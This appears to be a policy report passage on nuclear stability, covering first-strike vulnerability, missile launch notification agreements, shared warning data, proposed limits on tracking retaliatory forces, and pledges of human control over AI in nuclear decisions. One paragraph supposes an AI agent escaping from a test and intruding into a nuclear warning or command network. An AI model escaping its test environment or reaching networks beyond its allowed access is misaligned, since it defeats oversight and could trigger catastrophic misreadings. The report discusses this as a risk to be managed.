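A few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack. In the table above, ten warheads do only 18 per cent of the greatest possible damage, but that could still mean ten ruined cities. A leader also could not rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. These are strong reasons against a planned attack in peacetime, but they are weaker once a leader believes that nuclear war is coming anyway, because the leader no longer expects holding back to preserve peace.

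The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and a large advantage for more than a decade afterwards, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. China kept about 200 warheads, stored apart from their missiles, and nobody tried to destroy them. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen."

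The record is too short to rule out a small risk of nuclear war. Even if vulnerability had carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years would have been 82 per cent. China's old force also did not depend on launching quickly, so China avoided the risks that a government takes on if it responds to better sensors by planning to launch on warning or delegating launch authority.

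### Should the stronger side want its rival to be vulnerable?

Damage limitation means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, including by destroying them first. Supporters think it would save lives in a war and make threats more believable. The United States promises to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons, but an enemy may doubt that it would risk its own cities for theirs. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a strong American first-strike force would deter the Soviet Union from serious provocations short of an all-out attack. Ellsberg, who reports Kahn's argument, rejected such a policy and noted that it could conflict with deterring a Soviet first strike.

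Davis thinks analysts have exaggerated how much allies depend on a large first-strike force. In Davis's view, threatening to destroy one military base would probably coerce an enemy as effectively as a limited attack on its silos, because either would show a willingness to use nuclear weapons on the enemy's homeland. Davis also held that damage limitation was not feasible against the Soviet Union, even with a first strike. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* describes a 1960s study that found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such effort at less expense by building a larger attacking force. Pimpale argues that cheap AI-designed weapons might change that cost comparison.

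If damage limitation became feasible, people might be more willing to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 memo published by the Stanton Foundation suggests that almost everyone, including believers in the nuclear taboo, may come to support nuclear use as a counterforce strike becomes more likely to succeed. That support would make American threats more credible, but also give a rival more reason to fear an attack and launch early.

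In Schelling's model, a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise an enemy, because the enemy then has less reason to attack first. Similarly, if two partners who distrust each other keep separate padlocks on a shared vault and one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

Damage limitation therefore looks most useful against a small force that is already easy to find. Pursuing it against a state with a large force could provoke that state to build up its forces and launch early, which would defeat the effort to limit damage.

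### Four rivalries

*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) explains that American debates about disarming an enemy and the official emphasis on damage limitation have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war. Washington rejects this and describes damage limitation as a rational aim. American strategists in turn expect China to threaten to use nuclear weapons if it is losing a conventional war.

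Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the New York Times that these risks weigh heavily in China's calculations. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If the decision came between sighting a mobile launcher and firing at it, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 9 to 19 kilometres less before the United States fired. In a planned first strike, however, the president would have decided beforehand, so the time saved would matter much less.

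La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation contains no official Chinese statement. According to Actualno's *Страх в Китай*, Xi Jinping told Trump and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A deliberate Chinese first strike is unlikely because it would not save China from retaliation. A mistaken launch on warning during a conventional war is a greater danger, especially if American attacks had damaged China's few warning satellites.

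**United States and Russia.** Even if sensors exposed all of Russia's mobile launchers, it would still have its submarines. If just one submarine survived, with 16 missiles carrying four warheads each, the American threshold would still be about 72 per cent under the damage rule used in the table.

Russia nevertheless worries about its ability to retaliate. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Russia has reportedly kept its Perimeter system for retaliating after the loss of its leaders. The essay also links Russia's Poseidon drone partly to doubts about the credibility of its deterrent. A 2017 study by Alexander Velez-Green described a debate among Russian strategists about adopting a doctrine of pre-emption. The main risk is probably a false warning or an attack on Russia's command system, since neither side could expect to disarm the other.

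**India and Pakistan.** India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which Pakistan has never done. But Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, wrote in 2016 that there was a grey area over whether India might strike first if it thought a nuclear attack was imminent. In August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

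Such statements give Pakistan a reason to disperse its forces early. Crews would first have to take warheads out of storage, which India might see as preparation to fire. Flight times of a few minutes leave little room for launch on warning. Horowitz suggests that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted by automation, although this is a prediction, not a report of Pakistani plans.

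The Korean peninsula is where reciprocal fear comes closest to being official policy. South Korea's Kill Chain plan calls for conventional strikes on North Korean missiles if a launch seems imminent. A 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership or the nuclear command seems imminent. The law, as quoted by the Modern War Institute, also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system.

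North Korea could not escape retaliation by striking first, so its R is close to its D. But defeat in a conventional war would probably end its leaders' rule. In Ellsberg's version of the model, the threshold falls to zero if they consider such a defeat as bad as the result of striking first. They might hope that a few nuclear explosions at ports and air bases would stop an invasion.

The United States could also frighten North Korea by preparing for a war with China. The Stanton Foundation memo points out that it would be very hard to build a system that could track Chinese launchers but not North Korean ones.

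## What can shared warning data and launch notifications do?

A missile test or a bomber exercise can look like the start of a nuclear attack. The simplest way to keep a rival from misreading one is to announce it. The United States and Russia have told each other about tests of long-range missiles since 1988, with no reported interruption. In 2000 they also agreed to share data from their warning sensors, but they never did.

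### How a launch notification works

If the United States plans to test a missile from California into the Pacific, it sends Russia the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the area where the warheads should land at least 24 hours ahead. The message travels between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. When a Russian satellite detects a launch, warning officers can check whether it matches the announced area and date. If a radar then tracks the missile, they can also check where it is heading.

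A launch notification keeps officers from mistaking a real test for an attack. It does not help when a warning system reports launches that never happened, as Soviet software did in September 1983.

The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, published by the U.S. Department of State, covers long-range missiles fired from land and from submarines. A notice stays valid for four days, so a country doesn't have to send another if the launch is briefly delayed. For a submarine launch, the country has to name only a body of water or a quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, so the notice gives almost no help in finding the submarine.

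### The notice that never arrived

Norway announced its January 1995 research rocket launch in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crew. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. The 1988 launch notification agreement did not apply because it covers only American and Russian long-range missiles.

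A launch notice is useful only if every office between the sender and the officer at the screen passes it on. If there are five offices and each passes on 99 per cent of notices, about 5 per cent are lost. A country that can see 50 foreign launches a year would then face two or three unexplained ones. Software could remove most of these handovers by comparing each detected launch with a list of notices. The notices are short and standardised, so this needs little or no machine learning.

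AI might help more with launches that nobody has announced to the warning crews. Governments also warn pilots and ships away from areas where a missile or debris may fall, though they need not say why. Alberque and colleagues suggest using AI to collect these warnings, match them with past launches and predict future ones.

### Who has to tell whom

The table gives the main notification agreements. Russia took over the two Soviet ones.

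| Agreement | What countries announce | How far ahead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | Launches of long-range missiles from land or submarines | At least 24 hours | Shorter-range missiles |
| United States–Soviet Union, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | At least 14 days | Other exercises |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | No minimum | China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not joined |
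| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours | Cruise missiles, and missiles fired from submerged submarines |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Space launches, and missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired roughly towards the other country | 24 hours to 30 days | Two launches a year that each side may keep to itself |

Only the 1989 agreement deals with strategic warning, and it covers very little. It would not necessarily have applied to Able Archer, the 1983 exercise that alarmed Moscow, and it does not cover launchers leaving their garrisons or submarines leaving port.

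The Hague Code is a voluntary set of rules with 145 member countries. Russia began sending launch notices under it in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing the same. In 2010 the United States agreed to announce commercial and NASA space launches and most of its long-range missile tests, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

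Russia wanted its agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russia. A launch's direction is now a less reliable sign of whether it threatens Russia. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction.

A country cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later.

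### China's notices

China has no launch notification agreement with the United States, but in September 2024 it gave advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific, its first test there since 1980. It reportedly told the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. In July 2026 it fired another missile into the Pacific, this time from a nuclear submarine. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* relays a report that China told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea several hours beforehand.

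The following month, 41 countries led by the United States called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the statement and described China's notices as "goodwill". According to Vedomosti, Russia called the American appeal untenable and said it was not addressed to Russia.

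A few hours' notice of a launch can be enough to prevent a false alarm if the message goes straight to the warning crew. The 1995 incident is a good reason to want more notice, because messages often do not reach the crew directly. A commitment to give notice also matters more than a voluntary practice, because an unannounced launch is harder to interpret if China usually announces its tests but may choose not to.

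Alberque and colleagues think China may fear that launch notices would help American intelligence. A day's warning gives the United States time to move ships and aircraft into position to record the flight, and the recordings could help train missile-defence software. The concern is reasonable, since China worries about both American sensors and interceptors. China's agreement with Russia partly addresses it by letting each side skip two notices a year, and an agreement with Washington could do the same.

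### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Free Malaysia Today, *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does*, 2026).

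The treaty had also required each side to report when missiles, launchers or bombers moved between bases or changed status. These notices stopped in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation, so the treaty's expiry ended only the legal duty to send them. They could have been useful for strategic warning. If a satellite shows launchers leaving a base, it helps to know that their owner had reported moving them to another one.

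New START also included launch notices. On the day the treaty expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep sending them, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026). The 1988 agreement already required this and has no expiry date. A month later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti that the 1988 agreement was working.

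The 1989 exercise agreement also remains in force. American and Russian commanders in Europe restored direct contact in February 2026. In June the Russian foreign ministry said the hotlines with the United States still worked, according to Moskva 24. Most of the evidence that these arrangements still work comes from the governments themselves, but neither has publicly accused the other of skipping launch notices.

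Russia has even sent a notice before a real attack. In November 2024, it told the United States that it was about to fire an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at Ukraine. The notice made American officers less likely to think the missile was heading for a NATO country.

### The centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The center was meant to prevent a false warning from causing a missile launch, according to the American Presidency Project's text of the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000). Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to work there around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support.

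Each country would have reported launches that its own sensors detected. A missile report would have included the launch time and area, the missile's general type and direction, and the predicted time and place of impact. Reporting would have begun with the two countries' long-range missiles, and later phases would have added shorter-range missiles and more launches by other countries.

In a case like that of 1995, if the Russians had seen an unexplained rocket over the Norwegian Sea, their officers at the centre could have asked the Americans there what American sensors had detected. This would have helped only if the Americans had recognised the rocket as harmless or had received the Norwegian notice themselves.

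At first, mundane disputes delayed the centre. Fox News reported that, according to Pentagon official Philip Jamison, Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction. Jamison hoped that testing could begin at the end of 2002. But the new Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and Russia refused to bring into effect a related agreement on launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama, but the two governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

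The failure lasted more than a decade, probably because neither government wanted the centre enough to settle the tax and liability issues. By the time they returned to the talks, they trusted each other less.

NATO and Russia have shared radar data on aircraft before. Their Cooperative Airspace Initiative, meant to spot hijacked airliners, linked radar stations in Norway, Turkey and Russia through centres in Warsaw and Moscow. The two sides declared it operational in 2011 and abandoned it in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea.

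Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The 1988 agreement fits this pattern, since it requires little of either country and reveals little. But the pattern rests on only a few cases, and disagreement over missile defence might have blocked a more modest data centre too.

### Notices for drones and satellites

None of the agreements in the table covers drone flights or the manoeuvres of satellites already in orbit. A new agreement could require notice before a large drone exercise near a nuclear base, or before a group of satellites moves close to a rival's early-warning satellites. Notice of drone exercises would be clearly useful to Russia, because its doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that large numbers of drones have crossed its border.

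An agreement on drones could borrow from the 1996 rules for the disputed border between China and India. Before flying a military aircraft within ten kilometres of the border, a country has to report the type, number and altitude of the aircraft, and the time and area of the flight. A similar notice for drones would be easy to write and to check by radar.

Satellite maneuvers would need a higher threshold for notification. A country with 5,000 satellites that each adjusted their orbits once a week would have to send more than 700 notices a day. Nobody would read them all, and an important one could be missed. A rule limited to close approaches to warning satellites would produce far fewer notices.

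These notices would work for exercises but not for spying. A navy that has hidden underwater drones outside a submarine base will not announce them, and their discovery would be as alarming as before, perhaps more so if the navy had promised to give notice.

### Reviewing false alarms together

The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already requires immediate notice of unexplained missile incidents and of interference with warning systems. Governments could extend it to failures of warning software, such as a program that mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack.

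Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants militaries to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also proposes independent audits and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use.

A detailed report of what fooled the software would help an enemy fool it again. Governments could instead report that an alarm was false and which part of the system failed, but leave out the data that caused the alarm. They could also delay the report until engineers had fixed the fault.

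Reviewing an alarm jointly afterward would be easier than sharing data during it, because nobody would have to make a decision within minutes. If both countries' satellites were watching the same area during a false alarm and only one reported a launch, engineers could compare the two records and look for the cause, such as unusual sunlight. Agahi describes software that finds odd patterns in sensor readings. Such software could pick out the cases worth comparing.

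The American and Russian navies have reviewed incidents in this way for decades. Their 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea requires annual meetings, and they have missed only three. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement may have lasted because naval officers negotiated it and run it, which shields it from politics. Warning officers may find such reviews harder because the performance of their sensors is more secret than a ship's conduct.

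### The US–China AI channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

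VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that when the United States and China announced their AI incident channel, neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. The policy consultant Paul Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

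If an AI agent escaped from a test and got into a nuclear warning or command network, the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A quick message over the channel explaining the escape could help. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But the company responsible may not notice the intrusion for days, and until it does, its government would have nothing to report.

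A misreading of a satellite image by warning software is a different kind of failure, and nothing published so far shows that the channel would cover it. US and Chinese military officials could discuss it in their own crisis communication talks. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments have agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

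At the Shenzhen summit later that month, Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for China, Russia and the United States, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The three leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

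### When silence becomes alarming

Notices reduce the number of false alarms, but they also make an unannounced event more suspicious. In the earlier example of a crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack and a false alarm on one quiet day in 20, an alarm is right 17 per cent of the time. If notices explain nine out of ten false alarms, only one quiet day in 200 brings an unexplained one. But an unexplained alarm is right 67 per cent of the time, assuming an attacker never sends a false notice.

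A notification system could make things worse for a government whose threshold for striking first is 30 per cent. Without notifications, no single alarm would cross that threshold, but with them, an alarm from a launch whose notice was lost could. In a two-week crisis, there is about a 7 per cent chance of at least one unexplained false alarm. The government would be right to take such an alarm more seriously, but it would need a way to ask about it before acting, so the system also needs a hotline that someone will answer.

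An attacker might also use a notice as cover. If half of all attackers would do so, an event with a notice would still have a 10 per cent chance of being preparation for an attack, compared with 50 per cent for an event without one. Launch notices are fairly safe from this, because radar can show whether the missile is heading for the announced area. The India–Pakistan agreement is weaker because it allows several launches in the same period, which leaves room to combine a test with a surprise attack. Exercise notices are the easiest to abuse, because an army leaving its bases for an announced exercise looks the same at first as one that is about to attack.

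### Would anyone believe the data in a crisis?

If Russian sensors reported an American attack while shared American data showed no launch, the data should not change anyone's estimate of whether an attack was under way. The data would be correct if the alarm were false, but the United States would also have a strong reason to send the same data if it were attacking.

Shared data are more believable when both sides can see that something has happened and disagree only about what it is, as in 1995. Data from a third country could also help, because that country would have less reason to hide an attack. China now has early-warning satellites, so it could in principle tell Russia whether the United States had launched missiles, although Washington might not trust China to tell the truth.

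More detailed data would be harder to fake. A raw infrared recording would be more convincing than a report of "no launch", but it would also reveal how faint a launch the satellite can detect and which areas it watches. Under the 2000 plan, according to *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2000), each country would have hidden the source of its data and might have degraded some of them. A rival could check shared data against its own sensors in peacetime, and years of accurate reports would build some trust. But a government planning an attack would also send accurate reports until it needed to send a false one.

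The channel may not be open in a crisis. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Contact through it stayed limited even after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it. An exchange that runs automatically every day would be harder to cut off unnoticed, but a government could still stop it to show anger or resolve, or because it feared what the data revealed.

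### What notices cannot fix

Even perfect warning data would not protect a launcher that an enemy can find. Launch notifications can make an attack seem less likely, but if better sensors have lowered the threshold for striking first, announcing tests does not raise it again. If a government correctly believes its rival could destroy its missiles, there is no misunderstanding for shared data or notifications to correct.

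Some notices could make exposed forces easier to find. If a country announced which launchers would leave their garrison, when and by which road, the notice would reassure its rival's warning officers but also help the rival target the launchers. A safer notice would give only the week of the exercise and the rough number of launchers, much as the 1988 agreement lets a country disclose a submarine's location only to within a quarter of an ocean. The rival's satellites could still follow the launchers once they left, unless the two countries agreed to limit tracking.

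## Could states limit the tracking of each other's retaliatory forces?

Some proposals would restrict the search for missiles, because announcing a missile test does not protect a missile that an enemy can already find. Gottemoeller (2021), the chief American negotiator of New START, sketched several of these proposals in *The Standstill Conundrum*. She expected the United States, Russia and China to lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time, in 20 or 25 years.

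Gottemoeller thinks this "transparency parity" could be stabilising, because any extra missile a state built would be exposed too. But she expects every state to keep its weapons on high alert, which would be dangerous. If each side could destroy nearly all of the other's weapons by striking first, both would be more willing to do so.

The United States, Russia and China also look unlikely to be equally vulnerable to tracking. Stefanick expects American submarines to stay hidden for at least 20 years, while satellites may expose Russian and Chinese launchers sooner. Russia and China would therefore gain more than the United States from limits on tracking.

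Gottemoeller considers military responses, such as better decoys and defences, and three kinds of agreement. States could promise not to target retaliatory forces, they could exchange information about those forces and discuss how to make them safer, or they could limit the technology. She admits that past attempts to control technology are not encouraging. The table compares more specific limits.

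| Limit | What it would ban | How a breach might show | Who would give up most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine sanctuary | Hunting missile submarines in agreed waters | Sonar detects an intruder | United States |
| No trailing | Following a missile submarine | The submarine or its escorts notice | United States |
| Keep-out zones | Approaching satellites in high orbits | Telescopes and radar | China and Russia |
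| Cap on radar satellites | Exceeding an agreed number | Telescopes and radar | United States and China |
| No interceptors in orbit | Testing or deploying them | Tests and launches | United States |
| No-attack pledge | Attacking nuclear forces or their command | The attack itself, or malware found beforehand | Whichever side has the better conventional and cyber forces |

### Submarine sanctuaries

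The Soviet Union long wanted zones free of anti-submarine warfare (ASW). Marshal Yevgeniy Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, called for them again in 1993, according to Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander. The Naval Submarine League reports that Americans also raised the idea in unofficial talks with Soviet delegations. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) revived the idea for the Arctic.

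One design, in *Partitioning Nuclear Oceans*, would reserve a zone for each country's missile submarines. Other navies could enter with conventional weapons but could not track those submarines. International monitors would watch the boundary to check that nuclear-armed submarines stayed in their own zones.

Russia and China would lose little, since they already keep most of their missile submarines near home. The United States would give up much of the open ocean, which is its submarines' main protection. It could more easily accept a version that protected the Russian and Chinese bastions without confining American submarines.

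Such a zone would be hard to police. A circular sanctuary of one million square kilometres has a boundary about 3,500 kilometres long. If each seabed array could detect an intruder 30 kilometres away, about 60 arrays would cover the boundary. A range of five kilometres is more realistic for a quiet submarine and would require about 350 arrays.

A smaller zone would help a state that cheats. The search in Stefanick's example, which takes 180 days over three million square kilometres, would take about 60 days over one million.

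American naval writers had other objections. An article from the Naval Submarine League argued that sanctuaries would restrict other missions and intelligence gathering. Threatening missile submarines can also tie down the forces that guard them, and a sanctuary could free those forces to fight elsewhere. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, records American officials saying that the Soviet Union expected attacks on its missile submarines and had prepared for them.

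But the United States now has fewer submarines to spare for this mission. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, when American strategy was to threaten Soviet missile submarines in their bastions, and 50 in 2022. In a war over Taiwan, the navy might prefer to use its attack submarines against ships. It could therefore lose less by giving up this mission than it would have in the Cold War.

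### A ban on trailing

A rule against trailing missile submarines would be especially useful to Britain, which keeps only one at sea. But states could enforce it only against trailing they noticed, and unnoticed trailing is the most dangerous kind.

A navy could also break the rule by accidentally coming too close. A British and a French submarine collided in 2009 because neither crew had detected the other vessel.

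A ban on foreign underwater drones near submarine bases would be easier to enforce. The state that owns the base could search for drones with active sonar and recover one as evidence. The ban would make it harder to follow submarines from port with large numbers of cheap drones, though an attack submarine could still wait farther out.

### Keep-out zones in space

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, Carnegie Endowment, 2021) proposes that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's declared satellites in high orbits. Many of those satellites detect missile launches or carry messages to nuclear forces. This separation would not hide any launchers, but a government that trusted its warning satellites to survive would have less reason to launch its missiles for fear of losing those satellites.

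One satellite at a time could enter a zone after 24 hours' notice, but it would have to stay at least 250 kilometres away. Only seven satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would have had to move in 2021. From the edge of the zone, an attacking satellite would need about a day to reach its target, or six hours if it burned as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position.

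Acton and colleagues suggest checking nearby satellites every two or three hours. That may be too slow during a permitted visit, because a satellite starting 250 kilometres away could arrive in about two hours at the same average speed. Continuous observation during visits would reduce the risk.

The United States can probably verify most of the agreement already, and Acton and colleagues expect Russia and China to acquire the means to do so if they lack them. Russia and China would give up an option to threaten satellites that American conventional forces depend on, but they would gain protection for their own satellites, which becomes more important as both invest in early warning. The rule would not cover privately owned satellites, so a government might try to use a company's satellite instead.

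It would not work in low orbit, where a satellite travels 700 kilometres in about 100 seconds and constantly passes others. Having many satellites offers better protection there. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes an American general who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400.

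### Counting satellites does not count software

Governments can count radar satellites, but the count is a poor measure of how well the satellites track launchers. In the Congressional Budget Office's 2007 study, 21 satellites could detect a slow vehicle anywhere from 7 per cent or less to about 64 per cent of the time, depending on the signal processing. A state limited to 21 satellites could therefore greatly improve its tracking with new software.

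One large radar can search about as much ground as 100 small ones, so a treaty would have to limit the radars' power and antenna area as well as their number. It would also have to cover companies and allies that sell images.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that past treaties concentrated on missiles and other delivery systems because these are relatively easy to observe. An inspector can count missile silos, for example. Limits on tracking could be harder to verify because a computer that searches for launchers may look exactly like one that maps floods.

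Navies also need the satellites to find warships, relief agencies need them after earthquakes, and arms-control inspectors need them to count the launchers that a limit on tracking would protect. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* describes the long-standing rule that countries do not interfere with each other's satellites when these are used to verify treaties. Gottemoeller suggests extending that rule to the new sensor networks, and expects the networks to make verification much better.

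Targeting mobile missile launchers requires more recent images than counting them for verification. A six-hour-old image can still be useful for counting, but a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have moved 240 kilometres since it was taken. Companies could delay the release of images of missile areas, though relief agencies would need exceptions. A government could not easily prove that its own military was also waiting six hours for images.

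A state could instead promise to switch off its radar satellites over agreed areas. Receivers on the ground could detect a breach because these satellites transmit. But ground receivers couldn't detect the use of cameras or radio receivers, which don't transmit, and an attacker would learn from the agreement where to look. If one warhead destroys launchers across 28 square kilometres, the 1,670 deployed American long-range warheads could cover about 47,000 square kilometres. An agreed area on land would have to be much larger than that to protect the launchers inside it.

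### A ban on interceptors in orbit

Limits on weapons are easier to verify than limits on tracking. Acton and colleagues propose a 15-year ban, with possible extensions, on testing or deploying missile interceptors in orbit. A useful system would need hundreds of satellites and many tests, which would be hard to hide. The ban would still allow sensors that detect and track missiles.

In 2021 Acton and colleagues thought the United States would give up little by accepting the ban, because it was unlikely ever to deploy a useful system. The United States now wants one as part of its Golden Dome missile defence, and it would give up more if Pimpale is right that AI could make interceptors cheap. China and Russia would benefit most from the ban. In May 2025 they jointly condemned Golden Dome, including its plans to stop missiles before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call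 for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. Acton and colleagues expect the United States to demand something in return for the ban, such as limits on Russia's new nuclear delivery systems or an end to Chinese production of material for warheads.

One precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, including future ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in 2001, saying the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". The treaty had lasted almost 30 years, but it ended when the stronger side's aims changed.

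### Promises not to attack

A pledge not to attack nuclear forces would not require limits on sensors, but other states could not verify it in advance because nobody outside a military can see its target lists.

The pledge is harder to accept when a country mixes nuclear and conventional missile forces. If the United States could not tell China's nuclear intermediate-range launchers from the conventional ones, it would have to spare all 300 in a war over Taiwan, including about 200 that might be firing conventional missiles at U.S. bases. China could make the pledge more acceptable by keeping the two kinds apart. Otherwise the United States would need better surveillance to distinguish them and keep its promise, and that surveillance would also make a disarming strike easier.

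A useful pledge on cyberattacks would have to ban any intrusion into nuclear command networks, even for spying. Malware that copies messages from a network may also be able to block them, so the victim cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. The victim might find some intrusions, but proving who was responsible could mean revealing how it found them. Such a ban would also deprive the state with the best hackers of a source of strategic warning.

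### Why would the leader agree?

Many American strategists want fewer limits. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026) argues for abandoning mutual vulnerability because any two of the three largest nuclear powers could together gain first-strike superiority over the third. Speaking more generally about AI rules in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS said that neither the United States nor China has much incentive to restrict itself if it doubts that the other will do the same.

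The best reason for the state with better tracking to accept limits is that its rival's fear endangers it too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 80 million of its people, and better tracking would cut the toll to 60 million. Expected deaths would fall from 800,000 to 600,000. But if the rival responded by planning to launch on warning, and this raised the chance of war above 1.33 per cent, expected deaths would exceed 800,000 and the state would have been safer without the better tracking.

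If tracking could cut the toll to 8 million, restraint would not be worthwhile unless the chance of war rose above 10 per cent. The state ahead in tracking therefore has most reason to accept limits while its advantage is modest, and may no longer want them once a disarming strike looks feasible.

The rival also has to believe in the restraint, or it will keep its missiles ready to fire anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They warn that a promise that is easy to keep today may become very tempting to break once the United States is much stronger, and that a later president may have different aims. But they also note that a rival may already doubt that the United States could or would destroy it, so modest reassurance might be enough.

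### What the human-control statements cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. It also reports that China's state news agency said only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued that day does not mention AI, and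 Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that it sets no timeline for the promised nuclear talks.

These statements concern who makes the decision and don't limit what AI may be used to find. An AI system could locate every Chinese launcher, assign a warhead to each and present the plan to a president, whose approval would satisfy the 2024 statement. Bessent's wording is broader, but a human who approved a target list in a few minutes would still count as involved.

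The commitment rules out fully automatic launch, which a government might otherwise adopt if it feared losing its leaders. A government could still authorize commanders in advance to fire, since they are human. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to it.

### What a state can do alone

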